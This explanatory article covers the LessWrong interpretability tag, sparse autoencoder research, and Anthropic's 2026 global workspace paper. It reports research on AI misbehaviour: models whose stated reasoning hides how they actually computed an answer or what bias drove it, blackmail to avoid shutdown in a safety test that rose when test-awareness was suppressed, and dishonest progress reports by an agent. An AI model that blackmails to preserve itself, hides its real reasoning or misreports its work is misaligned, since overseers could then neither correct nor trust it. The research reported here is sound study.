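# The Interpretability (ML &amp; AI) tag on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

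## What the tag page says, how posts are added, and how it grew

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a site for essays and discussion about human reasoning. AI has since become one of its main subjects. The LessWrong team also runs the Alignment Forum, a smaller site that opened in 2018 for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Anyone can open an account and write on LessWrong, but only approved members can post directly on the Alignment Forum. Their posts also appear on LessWrong, and a member or moderator can promote a suitable LessWrong post to the Alignment Forum. The two sites share their topic pages, known as tag pages or wikitags. Each page has a list of posts on the topic and a short text that users can edit.

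One of these pages covers interpretability, which tries to explain, in terms people can understand, how an AI system's internal workings produce its outputs. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which takes in numbers, weighs them and passes on a result. Developers set the weights, often billions of them, through training, which adjusts them automatically until the outputs are good. The field exists because this process produces a working system without showing developers how it works.

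Researchers can record a network's activations, the numbers it computes at a given layer while it processes an input. These numbers encode features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as the fact that a sentence is in French. Researchers often treat the activations as coordinates in a space and a feature as a direction in that space, so French sentences lie further along the direction for French than English ones do. They can check for a feature by training a probe, a simple classifier that detects one property from the activations. If the probe works on new sentences, the information is present at that layer, though the network may not use it. Mechanistic interpretability is the more ambitious branch, which tries to work out the computations a network has learned, part by part.

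### The text

The AI Alignment Forum's *Interpretability (ML & AI)* page consists of three paragraphs and five links, followed by the posts. ("ML" is machine learning.) The first sentence defines interpretability as an ability of AI systems "to be understood by humans or other outside observers", which makes it a property that a system can have more or less of. In the third paragraph, the word means a field of research with subfields, which is how most of the posts use it. The "other outside observers" could include machines, which now often do the interpreting. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations of individual neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, and two posts on the list link to that work.

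The second paragraph is the most dated. It describes present-day systems as not very transparent because "the model can't tell you why it made that output", which makes the causes of bias hard to find. This is true of an image classifier, which returns only a label. A current chatbot will give reasons for almost any answer if a user asks, but it is unclear whether those reasons match the computation that produced the answer. Several posts on the list are relevant to this question.

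*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) describes how Anthropic's model Claude added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly, and combining them gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. In a July 2025 post, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks reported a similar mismatch in models that screen job applicants. The models' decisions varied with the race and gender that a CV implied, but their written reasoning gave no sign of this.

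The sentence on the tag page is too strong, because models can sometimes say why they did something. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose between options such as flats or loans according to hidden, randomly generated weights. The models were shown only the choices, but could then report the weights they were using with fair accuracy. A better case for interpretability is that a user cannot tell from a model's explanation alone whether it is correct.

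The third paragraph introduces mechanistic interpretability, with the example of finding circuits in transformers. A transformer is the type of network behind modern language models, and a circuit is a group of its parts that together do one identifiable job. The paragraph contrasts this with methods that trace an output back to pieces of the input, such as the pixels that led a vision model to output "horse". The distinction is useful because pixel attribution shows which pixels influenced the output, but not how the network processed them.

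Two of the links lead to general material: Wikipedia's article on explainable AI and the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. The Circuits Thread is a 2020 series in which Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, examined the inner workings of an image model. The other two entries both use the name Transformer Circuits, after the series in which Olah's later team at Anthropic has applied that approach to language models since December 2021.

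A newcomer who read only the tag page's three paragraphs would think interpretability was a way to debug biased classifiers. The newest method the text mentions is transformer circuits. It omits probes, steering a model by adding to its activations, and sparse autoencoders, which were the focus of much of the field's work from 2023 on and are the subject of the first post listed below the text. The words "alignment" and "deception" do not appear either, though deception is the danger that many of the listed authors most hope to detect.

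The most likely explanation is that the text is old. The *AI interpretability* page on the EA Forum, a sister site for the effective altruism movement, has the same first two paragraphs word for word. It credits them to a page by the user Multicore, dated 1 August 2020 and then titled "Transparency / Interpretability (ML & AI)". That was two months after GPT-3 came out and more than two years before ChatGPT. The EA Forum's version, last edited in May 2022, has a sentence on which organisations work in the field instead of the paragraph on mechanistic interpretability. The LessWrong and Alignment Forum pages have the same three paragraphs, including the misspelling "subfieds", and both show a last edit on 22 January 2025.

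### How a post gets onto the list

LessWrong added tags fairly late. In spring 2020 the site had only one, for posts about Covid, so that readers could see more or fewer of them. In July the team opened tagging to everyone and asked for volunteers to tag the archive. The interpretability page appeared within weeks. The team then imported the site's old, separate wiki, which made tag pages encyclopedia entries as well as lists of posts. A redesign in 2025 made them even more like encyclopedia entries.

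According to LessWrong's tagging FAQ, any user can apply any tag to any post, including their own. Applying a tag counts as a vote that it fits, and other users can then vote for or against it. Users can cast ordinary or strong votes, and a vote's weight also depends on the voter's karma, the score a user earns from readers' votes on their writing. The sum of the weighted votes is the post's tag relevance. The tag page lists posts whose sum is above zero, from highest to lowest unless the reader picks another order. The LessWrong team reviews tagging and can occasionally overrule the votes.

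In a hypothetical example, a new user whose vote counts for 1 tags her own post. This gives the post a relevance of 1, so it appears near the bottom of the list. A long-standing member then casts a strong vote worth 8 in favor of the tag, which raises the relevance to 9. Another member finds the post off topic and votes against the tag with a weight of 6, so the relevance falls to 3 and the post moves down the list. If one more reader votes against the tag with a weight of 3, the relevance falls to zero and the post leaves the list. The post's karma, which measures how much readers liked it, doesn't affect its relevance.

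That separation explains why the actual list is not in order of karma. On 19 September 2026, the copy of LessWrong's *Interpretability (ML & AI)* page on the alternative reader GreaterWrong began with "A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report", a one-minute read from April 2023 with 62 points of karma and five comments. The report it updates was sixth, with 156 points. "SolidGoldMagikarp", a 2023 post about nonsense words that make language models misbehave, had the most karma on the list, 680 points, but was thirty-seventh. A reader's question about which papers to start with was twenty-first, with 6 points.

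GreaterWrong does not show the relevance scores, so it is unclear how the small update reached the top. A few strong votes from high-karma users would be enough. A post at the top probably tends to stay there, because more readers see it and vote on it. The same three posts headed the AI Alignment Forum's version in October 2025. New work can still rise, as did a post on Anthropic's global workspace paper, which was posted on 6 July 2026 and was tenth by mid-September. But the order will mislead anyone who uses it as a guide to importance or as a reading list, because relevance measures how closely a post is about interpretability, in the opinion of the users who voted.

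### From 18 posts to more than 1,200

Under the LessWrong FAQ's guidelines, a tag should also cover at least three good posts, preferably by two or more authors, but not so many that it becomes useless, which means hundreds. The interpretability tag exceeded that limit long ago. A hand count of the GreaterWrong copy comes to 1,274 posts.

| Year of posting | Posts | Of these, at 1 point or less | Share |
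|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| 2021 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2022 | 120 | 3 | 3% |
| 2023 | 278 | 9 | 3% |
| 2024 | 222 | 8 | 4% |
| 2025 | 287 | 56 | 20% |
| 2026, to 18 September | 322 | 115 | 36% |
| Total | 1,274 | 191 | 15% |

These figures are approximate, and the count may be off by a few. One entry in the copy has a server error in place of the author's name. Some authors posted the same piece more than once. "The Assistant in Disguise?", for example, appears three times in August 2026. Because users do the tagging, the table reflects how diligently they tagged in a given year as well as how much they wrote. Thirteen of the posts are older than the tag, so someone must have tagged them later. The earliest is Daniel Filan's "Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning", from July 2018.

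The Alignment Forum's list is much shorter. It showed 400 posts in October 2025, while LessWrong's list has about 950 for the years through 2025. Because 400 is such a round number, it may be the most the counter can display. If it is the true count, more than half of the posts on LessWrong's list are not on the Alignment Forum's.

The table shows two quite different periods of rapid growth. In the first, from 2021 to 2023, the number of posts per year rose tenfold, and almost every post had some readers.

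On 15 August 2022 Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum published "A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking". Grokking is a puzzling behaviour seen in small networks, which memorise their training examples, fail on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly get those right as well. Nanda and Lieberum trained a very small transformer on addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around at 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They then worked out from the weights what the network had learned. It turned each number *a* into a position on a circle, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is a multiple of 2π/113. It combined two positions using the school trigonometry formula cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and the matching one for the sine. It then scored every candidate answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum. With a single value of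 *w*, some wrong answers score nearly as well, but the network added up the scores for several values, and only the right answer did well on all of them.

This also explained the sudden jump. The network developed the trigonometric method gradually while still relying on memorised answers, and its performance on new sums rose sharply only when training removed the memorisation. Nanda, Lieberum and three co-authors turned the post into a paper, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which tracked the gradual change with measurements taken during training. Nanda and Lieberum both later worked at Google DeepMind, where Nanda came to lead the mechanistic interpretability team.

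The network was tiny and did only one thing, so the result was weak evidence about language models. But it showed that at least one network could be fully explained, and other people built on it. The list includes later posts on modular addition in other kinds of network, on how mathematically natural the algorithm is, and on a rival account of why grokking happens. In February 2025 Subhash Kantamneni posted "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition", which reports that ordinary mid-sized language models use a related method.

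The grokking work needed little computing power, and Nanda spent the following months telling others that they could do the same. Between October 2022 and January 2023, Nanda published a guide to prerequisites, a glossary, a list of first steps and "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", an introduction followed by nine posts of project ideas sorted by area and difficulty. By March, another user had put the problems into a spreadsheet so that people could see who was working on what. The number of posts more than doubled in 2023. Not all of that rise was due to Nanda, since ChatGPT, released in November 2022, would have brought new people to the subject anyway.

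Newcomers could also join training programmes. MATS pairs aspiring researchers with mentors, including Nanda, for a few months, and ARENA is a coding course with a large interpretability component. Callum McDougall, who wrote much of ARENA's material, also set puzzles on LessWrong in 2023 and early 2024 in which readers had to work out what a small trained model was doing. Short projects that end with a write-up are very well suited to producing forum posts, but the list does not mark which posts came out of a programme, so the size of the effect is a guess.

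The second burst began in 2025 and is harder to interpret. The total for 2025 is slightly higher than for 2023, but 56 of the 2025 posts have 1 point or less, compared with 9 from 2023. Without those posts, the count fell from 269 in 2023 to 231 in 2025, so the rise in the total came from posts that hardly anyone voted for. In 2026, the numbers of both low-scoring and higher-scoring posts have grown. By mid-September, the list had 207 posts from that year with more than 1 point, which would make about 290 over a full year, a little more than in 2023. Some of the most recent posts will also gain votes with time.

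A score of 1 usually means that nobody except the author has voted, so the post was more likely overlooked than disliked. Many of these posts seem to come from people new to the field, which is sometimes clear from the title, as in "From Bartender to AI Safety Researcher" or "Catching the First Lie: An Outsider's Case for Studying Deception at Its Origin". Others report modest experiments on small open models, including one done "without GPU", on an ordinary computer. The tagging rules allow all of these posts, because a single vote from the author puts a post on the list and it stays until somebody votes it off. The FAQ advises against tagging weak posts that merely touch on a topic, but few people are likely to check the lower end of a list this long.

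Some of the 191 low-scoring posts may well be text written by chatbots. LessWrong saw enough of it to publish a policy in March 2025, which rules out unedited model output and expects authors who use a model to rework the text and vouch for its contents. But neither the score nor the listing distinguishes chatbot text from a careful first experiment by an unknown author. AI tools also make such experiments much easier to run, so the change may partly reflect an increase in honest small studies.

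## Sparse autoencoders: a method that passed between the forum, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The post at the top of the tag page updates a December 2022 report on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that break another network's activations down into features. Researchers wanted such a tool because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so reading a network one neuron at a time often fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

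The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Anthropic researchers showed in 2022 that small networks trained on artificial data do this.

Suppose a layer has two neurons but must represent three features, for French, legal text and recipes. It can assign them directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). A French text of strength 2 then produces the activation (2, 0). The first neuron goes up for French and down for both legal text and recipes, so it is hard to interpret on its own. The arrangement works only if the features seldom occur together. A French legal text, with both features at strength 2, produces (1, 1.732), and measuring along either the French or the legal direction gives 1 instead of 2.

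### How an SAE works

An SAE tries to recover the feature directions from the activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a list of feature strengths, *c* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction *d* and adds up the results, which gives the reconstruction *x̂* = Σ *cᵢdᵢ*. Training adjusts *W*, *b* and the directions to reduce the loss:

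‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α Σ |*cᵢ*|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds α to the loss for every unit of feature strength.

In the example, suppose the SAE has already found the three directions, also uses them as the rows of *W*, and has *b* = 0. For the activation (2, 0), the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns (2, 0). Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 would also give (2, 0), because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, but with α = 1 the penalty is 2 for the correct strengths and 5 for the others.

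If *b* is −0.5, the strength of French falls to 1.5 and the reconstruction becomes (1.5, 0). The error rises to 0.25, but the total loss falls from 2 to 1.75. An SAE trained with this penalty will therefore tend to underestimate how strongly a feature is present.

A real SAE has thousands of features or more, and nobody names them in advance. After training, researchers look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and try to work out what those texts have in common.

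### From a forum post to two papers

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried the method at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and described the results in an interim report, *Taking Features Out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders* (December 2022). They began with artificial data, so that they would know which features the autoencoder should find. They chose 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space as the true features, and made each data point by adding about five of them together at random strengths. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

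They measured success by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that match and 0 for two at right angles. For each true feature, they found the most similar SAE feature, then averaged these similarities. The SAE recovered nearly all the true features as long as the sparsity penalty was in the right range, although they had thought it might reconstruct the data well using the wrong ones. That range was fairly wide, with the largest workable penalty about ten times the smallest. The SAE could also have up to eight times as many features as the data without much harm.

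The results on a real language model, with six layers and 31 million parameters, were much weaker. Nobody knew the model's true features, so the team compared SAEs of different sizes, reasoning that those that had found the true features would have similar ones. The average similarity never rose above about 0.4. The team also gave a very tentative estimate that the model had more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later suspected that the team had not trained the SAEs for long enough, and regretted publishing the estimate because many readers took it too seriously.

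Conjecture published the work early so that others could build on it. An Anthropic researcher commented on the post that the company was working on very similar things. In *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, published in June 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs repeated the artificial-data experiment and released their code because Conjecture's was proprietary. They mentioned that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had also replicated the experiment.

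In September Cunningham and Riggs, with Sharkey as supervisor, published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), for which they trained SAEs on two small open language models. They scored each feature with the method OpenAI had used on GPT-2's neurons. GPT-4 described the feature, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the feature's activation on new passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

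SAE features scored much better than directions found by standard statistical methods in the early layers, but barely better in the last one. Many individual scores were modest. For the first five features in one layer, they ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. The SAEs also lost a lot of information. Replacing one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word, from 25 to 40.

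Anthropic's paper followed in October. Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer of 512 neurons, and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion of its activations. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text on which the feature was active, and 98% where it was strongly active. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script, which is evidence that the model used the feature. A second transformer, trained from a different random starting point, had a nearly identical feature.

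The researchers chose this feature partly because it was easy to check. Their broader tests found a problem with automated scoring. As a control, they trained an SAE on a transformer with random weights, which had learned nothing, and its features had a higher median score than those from the trained transformer. Many of them responded to a single word, so they were trivial to describe. Human judges preferred the features from the trained transformer, but the control means that high automated scores, including those in the September paper, are weak evidence that an SAE has found something a network learned.

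Anthropic also invited Neel Nanda to check the work. Nanda trained an SAE on a different one-layer model and found that many of the SAE's features made sense. But more than half were almost never active, and nearly all of these detected the same direction, which Nanda could not interpret.

Both papers cite the forum report. Cunningham and colleagues write that they are building on it and that it "motivated this work". Bricken and colleagues write that Sharkey and co-authors "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach". (Dictionary learning is the older mathematical problem that SAEs approximately solve.) Anthropic had been exploring SAEs as one of several options, and it treats the forum work as an independent response to its research on superposition. It therefore credits Conjecture with the emphasis on SAEs but not with the whole idea.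 In a later review of the report, Sharkey guessed that it had sped up this line of research by between 0.1 and 4 months.

### Wider use and growing doubts in 2024

SAEs spread quickly after the two papers. In February 2024 Joseph Bloom released SAEs for GPT-2 Small in "Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small". The residual stream is the running total that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. With Bloom's SAEs, people who lacked the time or computing power to train their own could study the features of a well-known model.

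Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also taken up the method. In April 2024 two of its members, Conmy and Nanda, used SAEs to look for better directions for steering a model. A single SAE feature for anger worked better than an existing anger direction, but their results for a direction that made the model talk about weddings were mixed.

Meanwhile, forum users were finding faults in SAEs. In March 2024 Wes Gurnee, who posts as wesg, published "SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological". Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions with random vectors equally far from the original activation, and found that the reconstructions changed the model's predictions more. If an SAE's errors were harmless noise, the reconstructions and the random vectors should have had about the same effect. The same month, another post reported that SAEs had found only 9 of 180 features describing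 the board in a network trained on the game Othello.

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) describes a more basic failure, in which SAEs learn combinations of the true features instead of the features themselves. The sparsity penalty can cause this. Suppose a network represents a red triangle with two features at right angles, one for red and one for triangle, each with strength 1. With α = 1, the penalty is 2. A single "red triangle" feature pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the same activation with strength √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. Training can therefore produce a separate SAE feature for each common combination, even if the network has no such features.

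In May 2024 Anthropic applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model far larger than those in the earlier papers. Stephen Casper, a frequent critic of the field on the forum, responded with "EIS XIII", complaining mainly that Anthropic had showcased interesting features without showing that SAEs beat simpler methods at any practical task. The criticism was fair, because in the 2023 papers researchers had mostly tested whether the features made sense to people, not whether they were useful. Anthropic researchers later compared SAEs with ordinary probes, but by then DeepMind was investigating the same question.

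### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind posted "Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research". They looked for a task that mattered to people outside interpretability and on which SAEs ought to do well, and chose detecting harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model.

The training data mixed harmful and harmless requests. The team disguised some of the harmful ones with jailbreaks, texts meant to get around a model's safety training. They also made harmless requests that looked harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous instruction contained. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and disguises, so a detector that had learned superficial patterns in the training data would do badly on it.

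The team compared two kinds of detector, a linear probe that uses all of a layer's activations and a probe that could use only a few SAE features. They expected the SAE probe to do better on the final test, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should have less room to learn accidental patterns.

The opposite happened. The score was AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the final test. A probe with one SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, an SAE probe did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

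Part of the problem was that the SAEs had lost relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's score on the final test fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the SAE trained on chats. After the 0.048 fall, the probe ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with about one in 1,000 before. On familiar requests the score fell by only about 0.002, so a test using only those requests would not have revealed the problem.

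The SAEs were useful in one way, for finding flaws in the training data. While inspecting their features, the team noticed one for question marks and realized that only the harmless training requests contained questions. They fixed this and similar flaws before the comparison. This also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to detect question marks.

The team decided to stop prioritizing basic SAE research and to try other directions, such as studying how training changes a model. They kept SAEs as a tool but thought the field had invested too much in them. They said that this experiment alone would not have changed their minds. Other groups had reported similar failures. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes more broadly and found that simple alternatives could match their apparent advantages. In a forum post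 about that work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that promising SAE results had repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

The best result for SAEs in such a comparison came from Anthropic. According to Smith and colleagues, its researchers took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt and found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting misuse related to biology. Kantamneni and colleagues, however, found that a more flexible kind of probe could generally do as well, so Casper's challenge had received only a weak answer.

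### Was it a fair test?

Several commenters thought DeepMind had drawn the wrong conclusion. One argued that the test was unfair to SAEs because a linear probe is close to the ideal tool when researchers already have a concept and a clean set of labelled examples. SAEs are appealing because they might reveal the concepts a model itself uses, which need not match human ones. A model could have a concept that overlaps almost perfectly with harmful intent, and an SAE that correctly found it would still score worse than the probe. The commenter suggested testing instead whether SAEs could predict the model's behavior, such as whether it would refuse a request.

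Samuel Marks of Anthropic thought that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that work better on new data. In Marks's view, the experiment tested whether detectors work better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs find those concepts. Marks also argued that a linear probe used only as a detector is hardly interpretability, because nobody looks at what it has learned. If so, its success would count against interpretability in general as much as against SAEs.

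Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind post, replied that the decision rested on many disappointing results and known flaws. Nanda would have accepted a narrow loss to the probes, but took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concept. Nanda added that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find good uses for them.

The objections succeed against the strongest reading of the experiment, that SAEs misdescribe a model. One unfavorable comparison cannot show that, and the DeepMind team had themselves become unsure whether even an ideal SAE should win it. The objections are much weaker against the team's decision, because a team choosing what to work on needs to know whether a method will help, and the burden was on SAE researchers to show that SAEs could do something that methods needing fewer resources could not.

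Marks proposed a use that would meet this standard. Suppose a classifier predicts people's jobs from their biographies but relies partly on gender, and the researchers only have data in which job and gender are perfectly correlated. They cannot easily train the bias away, but they can find the SAE features about gender and switch them off. Marks and others had already done this in an experiment, but deleting gendered words turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that this made the experiment less impressive but maintained that harder cases would have no such shortcut.

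### From activations to parameters

Later work has made the original hope for SAEs look less plausible. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, as Conjecture had at the start. Three of the four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. Conjecture's SAEs had recovered nearly all the features, but from data with only twice as many features as dimensions.

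Researchers still use SAEs to explore models and datasets, where a rough first guess is useful and they can check it by other means. The AI Alignment Forum's list includes an April 2026 post that applies SAEs to models of single cells. Some researchers have turned to natural language autoencoders, which express activations in words.

Sharkey and Braun, who co-wrote the 2022 report, have turned to a different approach. In the later review of that report, Sharkey named two problems that better training might not fix. SAE features may not be the ones the network uses, and a list of features does not show how they interact. Both problems arise because an SAE is trained only on activations, which are the results of a computation. The computation itself is in the weights, also called parameters.

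In January 2025 Sharkey, Braun and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, published "Attribution-based parameter decomposition". The method splits a network's weights into a sum of components, *W* = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + …. Each component should be simple, and for any one input, a few of them should be enough to produce nearly the same output as the whole network. In the earlier example, a component for French would be the part of the weights that processes French text, whereas an SAE feature shows only that the text is French.

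By May 2026 this line of work had reached language models, with the paper "Interpreting Language Model Parameters". Decomposing parameters has a clear advantage over SAEs because the components must add up to the real network and so can't leave any of it out. But many different sets of components can add up to the same weights, and nobody has a list of a real language model's true components to check against.

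## Anthropic's 2026 global workspace paper and the forum's tests of it

In July 2026 Anthropic presented a method that takes less compute than sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and detects only concepts a model is ready to express in words. Wes Gurnee, who had criticized SAE reconstructions on the forum in 2024, announced it on 6 July in *A global workspace in language models*, a linkpost that had 369 points and 67 comments by mid-September. The full paper is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026).

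The name comes from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialized processes in parallel, mostly without our awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that many of these processes can read. A person can then report it, deliberately hold it in mind and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations in language models that have the same functions. They take no position on whether models experience anything.

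### The J-lens and the J-space

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. At the end of the network, a fixed matrix *W* turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher score makes a token more likely to come next. An older method, the logit lens, applies *W* at an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. In early layers it often returns nonsense, because the later layers have not put the information into a form that *W* can decode.

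The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when one of its inputs changes very slightly. Here the input is the residual stream *h* at layer ℓ and position *t*, and the output is the final residual stream at the same position or a later one, *t′*. The researchers averaged these tables over positions and 1,000 prompts:

*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), for *t′* ≥ *t*

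Multiplying an activation by *J*(ℓ), rescaling and applying *W* gives a ranked list of tokens. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves what the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and *W* uses the first as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "ant". Suppose the later layers swap the two numbers. For the activation (0, 3), the logit lens ranks "ant" first, while the J-lens turns (0, 3) into (3, 0) and correctly ranks "spider" first.

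Each token therefore has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. The J-space is the set of activations that can be made by adding positive multiples of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. A commenter on the linkpost pointed out that this is not a subspace in the usual mathematical sense. There are more tokens than dimensions, so enough J-lens vectors could add up to practically any activation. Limiting the number of vectors keeps the J-space small. In the layers where it seemed to work as a workspace, it accounted for less than 10% of the variation in activations.

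### The experiments on Claude

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" vectors and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

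Across 50 two-step questions like this, swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the answer. This makes it less likely that the animal swap worked only because the vector for "ant" contained some "6".

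In a further test, the researchers built a vector for each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it, without using the J-lens. They then split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also held the concept's J-space part at its original value, so that later layers could not rebuild the new concept there.

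Some tasks did not depend on the J-space. The team gave the model passages in one language and replaced that language with another in the J-space, for example Spanish with French. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The team tested only eight passages, but the results were nearly the same for all of them.

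The evidence that many processes read from the same space is weaker. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent, as expected. But of 192 such swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 worked, or 101 at double strength. Swaps of number words failed especially often, perhaps because their J-lens vectors do not match the way the model represents numbers.

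The team also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests hardly changed. Anthropic wrote in its summary that Claude had "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which overstates the result. The model did much better on math problems when it could write out its working.

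One commenter suspected that the J-lens's design guaranteed that it would find a buffer of words the model might soon say. The best answer is an experiment on line lengths. The researchers asked for the first letter of the number of characters in a line, and the model answered "F", for forty-six. When they replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, the answer changed to "S", so the model was using a number it never wrote. Another commenter asked whether the method had found only words because it looked only for words. The authors accept that the model's real workspace may be larger than the J-space.

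### Hidden suspicions and trained reflections

In one of the paper's safety tests, an AI assistant reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. While Sonnet 4.5 was reading the emails, the J-lens showed "leverage", but also "fake" and "fictional". The unmodified model attempted blackmail in 0 of 180 runs. Removing the vectors for words such as "fake" and "simulation" raised this to 13 runs and cut the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test from 71% to 3%.

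Anthropic had asked Neel Nanda for a public review, and he was cautious about this result in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). Removing the vectors may partly stop the model from writing words like "test", which may in turn change its behavior. The experiment shows that the intervention changes behavior, but not that it does so by removing a suspicion the model hadn't expressed.

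The team also tried to use training to change what enters the J-space. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to give answers based on Anthropic's written principles, but did not train it on how to do the tasks. In a test where an agent had invented a software bug and then had to report on its progress, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked the model to reflect. Removing J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. Nanda liked the method but thought other theories could have suggested it too.

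The comparison with the brain is looser than the title suggests. The authors say that they have not found the separate specialized processors the theory describes, and that a transformer lacks the feedback loops that are thought to sustain a conscious thought in the brain. Anthropic also invited outside commentaries. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, describe several close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace. They had exchanged drafts and questions with co-author Jack Lindsey in May and June, and the paper changed partly in response.

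### Tests on open models

People outside Anthropic cannot inspect Claude's activations, so forum users tested other models. A failure in those models would limit how far the results on Claude generalize, but would not refute them. The tests came quickly because Anthropic had released its code and a J-lens made from as few as ten prompts worked well.

Nanda had seen a draft and, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tested the paper's claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda said they had replicated the core claims, but the detailed results were mixed. The tests on translation and misspelled words succeeded, and telling the model what to think about had a moderate effect on its J-space. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes or because the model was weaker than Claude.

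On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. This would be expected if the intermediate swaps worked by inserting the answer, which the Anthropic team had ruled out for Claude. Nanda thought the questions were too easy and involved pairs such as France and Paris, which a model may represent in similar ways. That is plausible, but the Qwen results still give little support to the paper's best evidence for internal reasoning.

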